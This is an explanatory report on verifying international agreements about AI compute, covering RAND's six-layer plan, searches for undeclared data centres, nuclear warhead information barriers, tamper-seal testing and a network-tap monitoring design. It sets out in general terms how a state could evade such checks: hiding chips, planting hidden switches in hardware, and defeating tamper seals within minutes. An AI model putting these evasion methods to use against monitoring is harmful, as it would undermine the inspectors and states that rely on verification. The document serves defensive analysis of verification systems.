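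Outsiders can examine only part of Nvidia's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how researchers pieced together the design from scattered and incomplete documents. The only open-source component was the GPU's kernel module, the driver software that connects the GPU to the operating system, and the researchers had to make informed guesses about some of the other parts. A cloud customer may trust Nvidia about the rest, but a rival state would want to see the design before accepting the reports as evidence.

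The parties should also plan for someone publishing an attack that no update can fix. If every declared data centre uses the same processor, the verifier could lose its evidence from all of them at once, and replacing the processors might take years. The parties could agree in advance on a fallback, such as more frequent inspections and a temporary limit on how many chips each data centre may connect.

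## RAND's six-layer plan for verifying an international agreement

A state can train a forbidden model by lying about what a declared data centre was used for, or by using a building it never declared, without breaking into a monitored chip. A threat model for an agreement between states therefore has to cover everything a country might do with its AI chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) try to cover all of this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that RAND published before formal peer review. The paper considers activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. It assumes the attacker is a major government determined to hide a violation. Chip designers, factories, cloud companies and users may all be helping it.

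### Four checks and four ways to cheat

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues adapt this to AI by splitting each question in two. If all four checks succeed, it follows that the state has not broken the rules through large-scale use of AI chips.

| What the verifier checks | How a state could cheat |
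|---|---|
| The state describes its declared uses accurately. | It invents a harmless history for a model, or hides a forbidden model's weights in an innocent-looking output. |
| The declared uses obey the rules. | It openly declares a model that lacks a required approval, and hopes nobody notices. |
| The declared data centres do no other large-scale work. | It finishes the declared work faster than it admits and uses the spare time for a secret run. |
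| The state has no large undeclared clusters. | It diverts chips to a secret site, or to a hidden room in a declared data centre. |

A state that wants to stay undetected will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If three checks would each catch 95% of violations and the fourth only 40%, a well-informed cheat has a 60% chance of escaping, and improving the first three doesn't change that. The exception is that a state might commit small violations in several places that add up to a larger one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the limit for the whole agreement.

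Many proposals for chips with built-in controls deal with only part of this list. For example, even perfectly secure new chips would not reveal a secret building full of older ones.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a family of similar methods that together cover all four checks. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone. Three layers rely on equipment and three on people.

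| Layer | What it could detect | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Work that doesn't match the chips' own signed records | Flaws in the chips, such as those that let an owner forge attestation |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Encryption, or a connection that has no tap |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the declared work needs | Errors in estimating how efficiently the chips run |
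| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about and reports | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees who can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, plans and purchases | Good counterintelligence |

The sensor layer illustrates how hard it can be to turn a measurement into evidence. The verifier counts the hours for which the chips were running, and then estimates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

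hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, and developers commonly reach around 50% in training. Suppose the verifier assumes 50% but the state has secretly learned to reach 60%. The declared work then leaves a sixth of the chips free, or more than 16,000 in a data centre with 100,000. If the verifier cautiously assumes 60% and an honest state reaches only 50%, a sixth of that state's computing looks suspicious.

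Baker and colleagues suggest comparing detailed power patterns as well, since a more efficient method might change them. They also suggest helping honest states run their chips more efficiently. But they accept that sensors and taps will leave sizeable margins of error, so these layers suit an agreement that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. The sensors also can't show whether the declared work happened, so trusted computers would rerun random parts of it to check.

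People are easier to deploy than new equipment, but a government can watch and threaten them. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower's wouldn't stand out. The verifier could also show employees the declarations about their own work, because someone who doesn't know about a secret project might still notice a false statement.

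A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 in 200 chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 76%. With a team of 20, it would be about 10%. AI systems that do more of the research could shrink the team further, although someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

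### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

If two layers each miss 20% of violations and their failures are independent, 4% of violations (0.2 × 0.2) escape both. The second layer adds no protection if it misses the same violations as the first, because 20% still escape.

Six independent layers of this quality would miss about 0.006%. But if the three equipment layers always failed together, and the three layers that rely on people also always failed together, the six would miss 4%, five times as much as three independent layers (0.8%).

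Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". That seems too generous for several pairs, partly because of weaknesses that they describe themselves.

* Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies all depend on someone who knows about the violation. A small, carefully vetted team could defeat all three. Intercepted messages and hacking are partial exceptions, because they don't need anyone to talk.
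* Both the taps and the sensors need trusted computers to analyse their data. If those computers use the same model of chip as the suspect, a flaw planted by its designer could falsify both sets of results. The verifier can defend against this by having the suspect's code converted to run on different hardware and comparing the results.
* All three equipment layers concentrate on AI chips, so training that used enough consumer electronics could escape them all.
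* Chips that refuse forbidden work can't by themselves reveal older chips without that feature. The verifier must first find those by other means, probably people and satellites.

Layers can also interfere with each other. Confidential computing encrypts the traffic that a network tap needs to read, so the parties might have to share keys inside protected equipment or switch the encryption off during normal operation. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for foreign intelligence services to hack them for evidence.

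The most useful independence is probably between equipment and people, because defeating the equipment requires people who might reveal the scheme. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals and the factory tests for anomalies. A state could still keep such a change secret, but it would have to corrupt the approval process as well as the chip.

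More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent layers raised a false alarm about an honest state in 5% of years, there would be at least one false alarm in about 26% of years. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to respond in stages. It would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site or workers more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only in extreme cases.

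### Which specialists the chip problems need

Baker and colleagues list six reasons to doubt the security features in current AI chips. The last column of the table below suggests specialists for each problem.

| Problem | Example or difficulty | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. | Researchers who attack hardware |
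| Weak security practices | Academics said that chip makers rarely ask leading laboratories to test their products. | Red teams, and designers of dedicated security circuits |
| Trade-offs with performance | An expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up speed. | Chip architects, and buyers who will pay for security |
| Untrusted suppliers | The designer or the factory may have planted a flaw. | Reverse engineers, and experts in mathematical proofs about circuits |
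| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and its network. | Specialists in side channels, tamper detection and inspection |
| Flaws that nobody can patch | Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. | Firmware engineers, and planners who can arrange replacements |

An untrusted designer is an especially difficult problem. Hardware-security research often assumes that the factory is dishonest, so the standard test checks whether the finished chip matches the design. A dishonest designer can put a backdoor in the design itself, and the chip would still pass that test, so the verifier has to examine the design as well.

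To compare a chip with its design, engineers remove its layers one by one and photograph them with an electron microscope. This is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest destroying many chips at once and examining a different layer of each. This would be faster but considerably more expensive, and it relies on the sampled chips being representative.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because their designers can keep them simple and buy parts from suppliers the verifier trusts. But the devices still sit in the owner's building, where the owner could tamper with them.

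### What the outside experts contributed

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. They found these experts through their professional networks, papers they had read, and recommendations from early interviewees. This is a sensible way to recruit in a small field, but it may favour people who already think verification is worth pursuing.

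Experts with broad knowledge saw draft diagrams of the plan and answered questions about whether it left out any methods, misjudged how reliable a method was, or overlooked problems. Specialists answered narrower questions, such as how precisely physical measurements could reveal a chip's utilisation, or how likely it was that Nvidia had implemented confidential computing securely on the H100.

One interviewee warned that imitating an AI chip in software would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real chip, so a verifier could check a small sample of work this way but not a whole training run. Another interviewee was confident that a small, open-source hypervisor could be secure enough for high-stakes verification after extensive auditing.

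Many of the computer-security experts interviewed said they did not normally plan for these scenarios, in which the verifier may be unable to trust either the chip designer or the cloud company.

Baker and colleagues looked for attacks themselves, rather than asking experts to score them as RAND's study of model-weight theft did. They revised each method and repeated the process until going further would have required a separate research project. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but nobody has yet tested most of those answers against a skilled opponent. They recommend pilot projects first, then attacks by world-class red teams, and only then mass production. Until that work is done, they expect that a determined state could get around the equipment layers.

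### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Undeclared data centres are probably the weakest point of the plan. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small such a site can be before the usual methods stop finding it. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impractical.

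Their main evidence is cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment that would look out of place on most buildings of that size. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment resembles what many hospitals and hotels use. At 100, the site fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive outside.

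A program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was only one test on a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the owners of these data centres weren't trying to hide them. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

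A site with 10,000 H100s is large enough to matter. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of a peak of about 10¹⁵, the site would take this long to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations:

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find only sites at least 625 times that size. The draft would also forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar equipment, but a container of chips still wouldn't look suspicious.

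Tracking the chips is more promising than searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research institute, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, although the missing chips probably don't all belong to one owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips.

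Baker and colleagues would track new chips from the factory until their destruction, with random inspections. This tracking would not cover chips already sold, so a state would have to declare those when it joined the agreement. A state planning to cheat could hide some of them before inspections began.

A state might also put a data centre underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether anyone could build an underwater one large enough to train advanced models, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have experience with underwater data centres, so hiring one of them would create more potential whistleblowers.

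### How the choice of attacker and scope changes the result

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart are more explicit about the attacker's resources. They assume an OC5 state that has physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, which is more than RAND allows for an OC5 operation. They want verification to make violations many times more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take over 25 years.

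Scher and Thiergart also warn against inferring what a state can do from what companies do today. A company may train a model in one large data centre because that is cheapest, but a state could accept the extra cost of spreading the work over sites with 5,000 chips each. A verifier that watched only the largest sites would then miss the training. Like Baker and colleagues, they therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, though they think a search may still work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

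The plan assumes strong political will for an agreement and depends heavily on it. Inspectors and cameras could start counting chips almost immediately, whereas secure location checks built into the chips still need years of development. Without that political will, governments might refuse to admit inspectors, and the method that is ready soonest would be unavailable.

Koopmanschap and Barten study only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors (CPUs). They say their confidence in controlling monitored chips depends partly on this limit.

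A register of AI chips that leaves out consumer cards could miss a large amount of computing power. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have the same peak arithmetic speed as 33 H100s, so about 30,000 cards would match the 10,000 H100s in the example above. In practice, the cards would be considerably worse for training large models because they have less memory and slower connections, but a state willing to waste money might accept this.

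Including every gaming card would also be costly, because inspectors would have to inspect shops and homes. Monitoring bulk purchases and the factories that convert gaming cards for data centres might be more practical. Whistleblower programmes could also help, since a network of thousands of cards would probably involve many people.

Excluding CPUs seems less serious for now, because they are much less efficient for training, but that could change if CPUs gain powerful AI circuits. An agreement could also make large CPU clusters more common, since Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work onto CPUs so that verifiers don't have to identify it on AI chips. A cheater could then hide among many legitimate clusters.

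Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how the United States and China would each check that the other's enforcement is genuine, which may be the most serious omission for a treaty between rivals. The last resort they propose for a suspicious data centre is to cut off its power, which works only if the verifier can both make the owner comply and confirm that the chips have stopped.

They suggest studying limits on AI research, which could slow the fall in the computing power needed for a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including methods for finding covert projects. But a small research team with an efficient new algorithm needs far less space and electricity than a data centre, so verifiers would have to rely even more on people.

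## Nuclear warhead inspection: measuring equipment that neither side trusts

Long before anyone proposed a monitor for AI chips, arms-control engineers were trying to build one that two rival states could both accept. An inspector has to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, because a state could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. But the inspector must not learn the warhead's design.

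Treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided this problem. Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, explain that inspectors mainly checked missiles and other delivery vehicles, and counted warheads only through the vehicles they belonged to. A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, would require inspectors to examine individual warheads.

The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a warhead emits gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector can pick up from outside. But the same readings can reveal how much material the warhead contains and how the designers arranged it, which every nuclear state keeps secret. If the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons, a leak could also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear states to help such countries acquire nuclear weapons.

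### One reading, two demands

The proposed solution is an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures. It takes the secret reading, compares it with agreed criteria and releases only a yes or a no, usually shown to the inspector as a green or red light. Arms-control engineers call the prover the "host" because it owns both the warhead and the building.

The inspector and the host need different assurances about the equipment. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) calls the inspector's assurance authentication, which means verifying that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it to falsify the results. The host needs certification, which means verifying that the equipment reveals nothing sensitive. The equipment also has to work reliably for years. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* (MacArthur,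 2002) reports that engineers had thoroughly researched reliable systems that satisfied one party, but not reliable systems that satisfied both.

Alexander Glaser of Princeton, quoted in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), explains that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light". One way is to include what Tolk calls a hidden switch, which lets the equipment work correctly during tests and give altered results in real use. Tolk recommends the checks in the first column below and warns that performance tests can't detect a hidden switch. The other gaps listed follow from how each check works.

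| Check | What it can find or prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Buying parts anonymously | Parts that someone altered for this buyer | A flaw that the maker put in every copy |
| Dismantling randomly chosen machines | Alterations to some or all of the machines | Alterations made after the choice |
| Comparing parts with a trusted copy under X-rays or a microscope | Added or changed circuits | A flaw that the trusted copy shares |
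| Comparing software with a trusted copy | Changed programs | Changed hardware |
| Measuring known samples | Faults and inaccuracy | A hidden switch |
| Sealing the machine in a tamper-evident case | Interference between checks | Interference that someone has covered up well |

Random choice is probably the most powerful of these checks. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical machines, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine to their own laboratory. If the host has altered one machine, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it and a 90% chance of taking it to their laboratory. If it has altered all ten, they will have nine altered machines to study.

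This works only if the laboratory can recognise the alteration. The inspectors also have to take their samples before the measurement, because a machine that has measured a warhead may contain secrets and the host won't let it leave. They can therefore never dismantle the machine whose result they relied on.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways for the agency to inspect plutonium from weapons without learning secrets. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes a machine called the AVNG. Experts from all three parties had provisionally agreed on its specification.

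The AVNG would check three attributes. The object must contain plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, and the mass must exceed an agreed threshold, which the experts had not yet set. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* defines weapon-grade plutonium as at least 93% plutonium-239. In a sample containing only plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, a ratio of 0.1 would mean about 91% plutonium-239 (1 ÷ 1.1), so the limit would also admit plutonium slightly below weapon grade.

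The detectors and computers would sit in shielded cabinets, and any data leaving them would pass through a device that transmits in only one direction. The programs would be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the readings in memory that empties when the power goes off. A "security watchdog" would cut the power if anyone intruded during a secret measurement.

The specification gave the machine two modes to help the inspectors trust it. They can see all the raw data in open mode, which is for unclassified samples, but only a yes or no in secure mode. The watchdog doesn't pass the mode to the computers that make the measurement, so the mode couldn't trigger a hidden switch in them. Something else might still trigger it, such as a signal that the host had hidden in the radiation. The main defence is simple hardware and software, which leave less room for a hidden switch.

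American engineers built two prototypes, which they demonstrated in 1999 and 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest letting the host read error codes privately through another one-way connection. This would make repairs easier, but the inspectors would have to trust the host's explanation of why a machine had failed.

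Calibration was also difficult because inspectors can verify only unclassified samples for themselves, and these may be quite unlike the plutonium in a weapon. Langner and colleagues describe a simulator that imitates a detector's electrical pulses, so that inspectors can test the electronics, though not the detector itself, without relying on the host's samples.

Political support faded in both countries, and the initiative ended without a deployed system, although scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype AVNG in 2009. Even a perfect AVNG would have confirmed only that a container held enough weapon-grade plutonium. That was sufficient for putting plutonium under inspection but not for counting warheads, because a host could fill a container with plutonium from its stores.

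### What the UK and Norway learned by designing a device together

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first project of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They first built a device to recognise cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute for the materials in a weapon. A later device checked the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes it as a light, battery-powered instrument made from standard electronic parts.

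The team wrote the software in both Ada and assembly language to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is a high-level language that a compiler translates into instructions for the processor, while assembly language is much closer to those instructions. Ada is easier for people to read, but the reviewers also have to trust the compiler.

In 2012 the team tested the device at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams. The team then improved the device's accuracy and tested the new version on standard samples in 2014. The device can now confirm weapon-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments call it a research tool. They hadn't yet worked out how to interpret its result for an unknown object in a working weapons facility.

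An exercise in December 2010 was more informative about threat models. Norwegian inspectors visited Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, whose staff played a nuclear-armed country called Torland. For security reasons, the hosts gave them no building plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might remove material, or judge how vulnerable the seals and the radiation detector were. They were also unsure whether the host could fool the detector, and left without a suitable inspection strategy.

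The two governments concluded that the parties need to discuss the site at length before anyone visits it, and that the rules must cover equipment as well as people. They also suggested sorting secrets by the reason for keeping them. A host can't share a warhead's design, but it might share details of a building's physical protection and then change how the building is guarded to compensate. The operator of an AI data centre could treat its floor plan the same way.

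Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which is a belief about the other side's motives. They warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake the resulting trust for confidence in the process.

### A processor with 4,237 transistors

Kütt and Glaser (2019) reviewed this history in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* and concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced "no viable and widely accepted system". Engineers had found it difficult to show that a device contains no hidden switches or side channels. Testing can reveal a flaw, but there is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has none.

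Kütt and Glaser blame complexity. Most projects had aimed for simple equipment but failed to build it. One American prototype used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser therefore built their own device around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has about 19 million times as many. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502's circuits and built a working replica, transistor by transistor. It also seems implausible that anyone in the 1970s hid a flaw in the processor to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist.

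The device compares an object with a template, a reading from an item that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might get one by choosing a warhead at random from a missile. The computer sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bins and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays counted in a bin and Tᵢ is the number expected from the template. If the template predicts 10,000 and the detector counts 10,300, that bin adds 300² ÷ 10,000 = 9 to the total. Random variation adds about 1 per bin on average. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the pass mark at 100, and real parties would negotiate it.

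Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small laboratory sources in place of a warhead. They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, and another 150 times with a weak caesium-137 source added, and the two sets of results were clearly distinct. This is good evidence that an old computer can do the calculation, but it doesn't show that a host could not cheat. The host might substitute a modern chip that looks like a 6502, and the device also needs newer parts to power the detector and convert its signals. Kütt and Glaser published the circuit designs and plan to use X-ray microscopy to compare chips with the known 6502 layout.

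The prototype may also have a certification problem. It stops after 262,144 counts, which takes about 131 seconds at 2,000 counts a second, so a source twice as strong would take about half as long. Tolk gives this as an example of a side channel, because an inspector with a watch could learn something about the warhead's radiation. A simple defence would be for the device to wait and always show its answer after the same interval.

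The template also contains secrets, so someone has to store it safely. Glaser has proposed recording it on punched cards, with masks that reveal only selected features.

It would be hard to take the same approach with AI. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 1 MHz processor would need more than 30 years to repeat one second of that work, even if it could perform one operation per clock cycle. Very simple processors could still handle small jobs such as checking a seal or comparing a few totals. The network-tap design for AI data centres avoids the need for a powerful chip that both sides trust.

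### How well do seals work?

Most of these schemes rely on seals to protect the equipment between inspections. From the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, tested how well seals work. The Los Alamos study *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* examined 79 designs and found quick, low-tech ways to defeat every one. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported on 198 more. In later talks, the team put its total at 244 different designs, about 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards.

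Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that researchers in one study took between three seconds and two hours to defeat a seal, with an average of four minutes. In most cases they opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage. They used tools and materials that almost anyone can get. Expensive seals were hardly any better, since each extra dollar in a seal's price added, on average, less than a second to the time needed to defeat it.

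One practised person could defeat the seals on 1,000 AI chips in about 67 hours, at four minutes each. If those chips were among 100,000 in a data centre and inspectors recognised only one in ten of the altered chips they examined, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 26% chance of finding any tampering. Modern enclosures with electronic sensors may be much harder to defeat than the seals Johnston tested, but a high price is not evidence that they are.

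The study of 79 seals found that minor, inexpensive changes could dramatically improve many of them. Johnston (2006) says in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* that every seal can be defeated, and that the best choice depends on the adversary, the container, the staff's training and other details.

Johnston also found that manufacturers, vendors and users tend to greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. This is a strong reason to have people who neither designed nor sell a seal try to break it. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, recommend such adversarial assessments for nuclear safeguards.

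Tolk would have every party to a treaty assess the equipment, so at least some of the assessors would be independent of its designers. But a state that plans to cheat has good reason not to disclose any weakness it finds. The verifier therefore needs its own assessors, and outsiders with no stake in the treaty would also help.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that AI treaties would plausibly share several problems with nuclear ones, including powerful adversaries, sensitive information and the need to check national inventories of items with civilian and military uses. It also warns that states would probably accept only less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority in 2023. The report predicts that this difference would shrink if the risks became more pressing.

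A warhead inspection examines one object at one moment, and the physics of plutonium doesn't change, but an AI monitor has to follow a computation for months while engineers replace software and parts. No physical signature distinguishes a forbidden training run from a permitted one as clearly as radiation distinguishes plutonium from lead. The same chips may also serve companies, researchers and an army, so the inspected state has many more unrelated secrets to protect.

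In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Daley adds that better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a run that stays within the limit may still produce a dangerous model. He considers nuclear history useful for its methods but not as a model of the strategic situation. Some nuclear agreements rest partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability, but a state that expects a lasting advantage from leading in AI may see little reason to accept monitoring.

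His main argument is that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. To check this, each might ask for data on the other's chips, networks and workloads. The data would provide more assurance, but also show how quickly the other state could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were. Releasing less data would leave more uncertainty, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use it to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI analysis would help to catch cheats, but it would also extract more secrets from the same records, including those collected years earlier.

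Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if a monitor gives them often enough. Hourly answers about whether the chips are training couldn't carry a model's weights, but they could reveal a laboratory's schedule. The parties could reduce this leak by having the monitor report less often and at fixed times, though they would then learn of a violation later.

The nuclear projects only partly support Daley's argument. In 2010, the Norwegian inspectors needed some of the host's secrets to judge their own equipment. But the AVNG's open mode and the published British-Norwegian design gave inspectors more assurance without exposing any warhead. Extra assurance seems to require revealing far fewer secrets when it comes from studying the instrument than when it comes from watching the sensitive activity more closely.

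Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and disclosed, but doesn't claim that anyone can yet guarantee this against a state. Any design will leave some uncertainty, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

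## The network-tap design: two states that each suspect the other

Arms-control engineers never found a measuring device that both a warhead's owner and a foreign inspector would accept. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to monitor AI data centres without such a device. In its design, each state relies only on computers it made itself and checks everything the other state's computers send out. The only parts both states must trust are simple optical ones, which contain no logic and can be examined by either side under a microscope.

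The main device is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a data link. Cankaya would put taps on the cables that connect AI servers to the outside world and wants to build them from parts already on the market. The whole system should take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%.

Cankaya wants evidence of each piece of AI work, because totals can't show whether states are following many of the rules they might want. For example, two governments might agree to run only approved models, or to ban uses such as covert influence campaigns, and a count of operations wouldn't reveal a violation of either rule. The hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya argues that a system able to catch this could also catch unapproved models and secret training.

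### One request, from question to verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre.

1. The question enters a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each group of data packets. Its circuits don't interpret the contents, so they can't tell where the answer begins or ends.
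3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two. Both states receive the same hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The prover calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has sent the correct hashes and no other data.
5. The prover keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest, which is a list of its claims about which hashes belong to which request.

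The verifier now has a cryptographic commitment to the answer, in the form of a hash, but hasn't read the answer itself. Months later, it may pick that hash as part of a random sample.

6. The verifier sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed room in the prover's data centre.
7. The prover supplies the plaintext, the relevant part of the manifest and the technical details needed to repeat the work.
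8. Several computers, each of which a different party trusts, check that the plaintext gives the recorded hash. They then run the model again on the same question.
9. If the model gives the same answer, screening software checks whether the model was an approved one and whether the use was allowed.
10. The computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree, and both states receive it.

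If everything is in order, the verdict can be as short as a list of the hashes checked. A prover that can't produce plaintext matching the hash has failed the check outright, but a different answer in step 8 could mean either that the prover lied or that something broke. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The delay between recording and checking helps the verifier. The prover has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. The verifier can also examine old records with newer software, so a prover that cheats has to guess which tricks will still work years later.

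### Whom each state has to suspect

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to hide forbidden work. The verifier is another government working with all its companies to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data. Both are among the world's most capable attackers. A Chinese verifier checking an American data centre would therefore distrust an American AI chip, and so would a Chinese prover afraid of American spying.

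The table shows how Cankaya would treat each part of the system.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | People who enter or leave, and the devices they handle; radio and sound from the prover's servers; the cables of the taps and other sensors; the outer perimeter |
| Inspected occasionally, at random | The optical parts that control where data can go; the sensors that listen for radio and sound; who made each device; any tamper-evident seals |
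| Never trusted, even after inspection | Any digital chip from outside the country that relies on it; any foreign software, unless a mathematical proof can show that it works as specified |

The requirement in the last row is very hard to meet, because few countries can make advanced chips. It is easier to meet if the trusted devices only do simple jobs such as hashing and comparing, since older factories could probably make those devices.

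Either state can build a replica of the system and practise attacks on it in secret, so the other can't count on early failures as a warning. A prover gains little by switching off a tap, because the verifier would notice the missing hashes. The prover would have to make the tap produce false hashes that still pass when somebody reruns the work to check them. Cankaya expects attackers to prefer tampering in the supply chain, tampering during installation or secretly swapping hardware, and proposes guards and random inspections in response. A verifier could try to recruit the inspectors and guards, so the prover may insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

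### When cheating stops paying

Cankaya assumes that even a hostile state will want to hide its cheating, and uses the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Suppose cheating brings a gain G, the verifier catches it with probability p, and being caught costs C. If the cheat keeps its gain even when caught, it can expect

G − p × C

Cheating therefore has a negative expected return if p × C is greater than G. If the loss from being caught is five times the gain from cheating, the verifier needs a detection probability above 20%. If being caught also cancels the gain, the expected return is (1 − p) × G − p × C, and the threshold falls to G ÷ (G + C), or about 17%. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya also describes the goal as making the expected return of cheating negative.

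Since a covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, the verifier can combine several imperfect checks instead of relying on a perfect one.

Under this condition, a state that keeps its gain when caught will cheat even if detection is certain, as long as G is greater than C. This might be true of a government that expects a decisive military lead or doubts its rivals would respond, and a tap can't change either belief.

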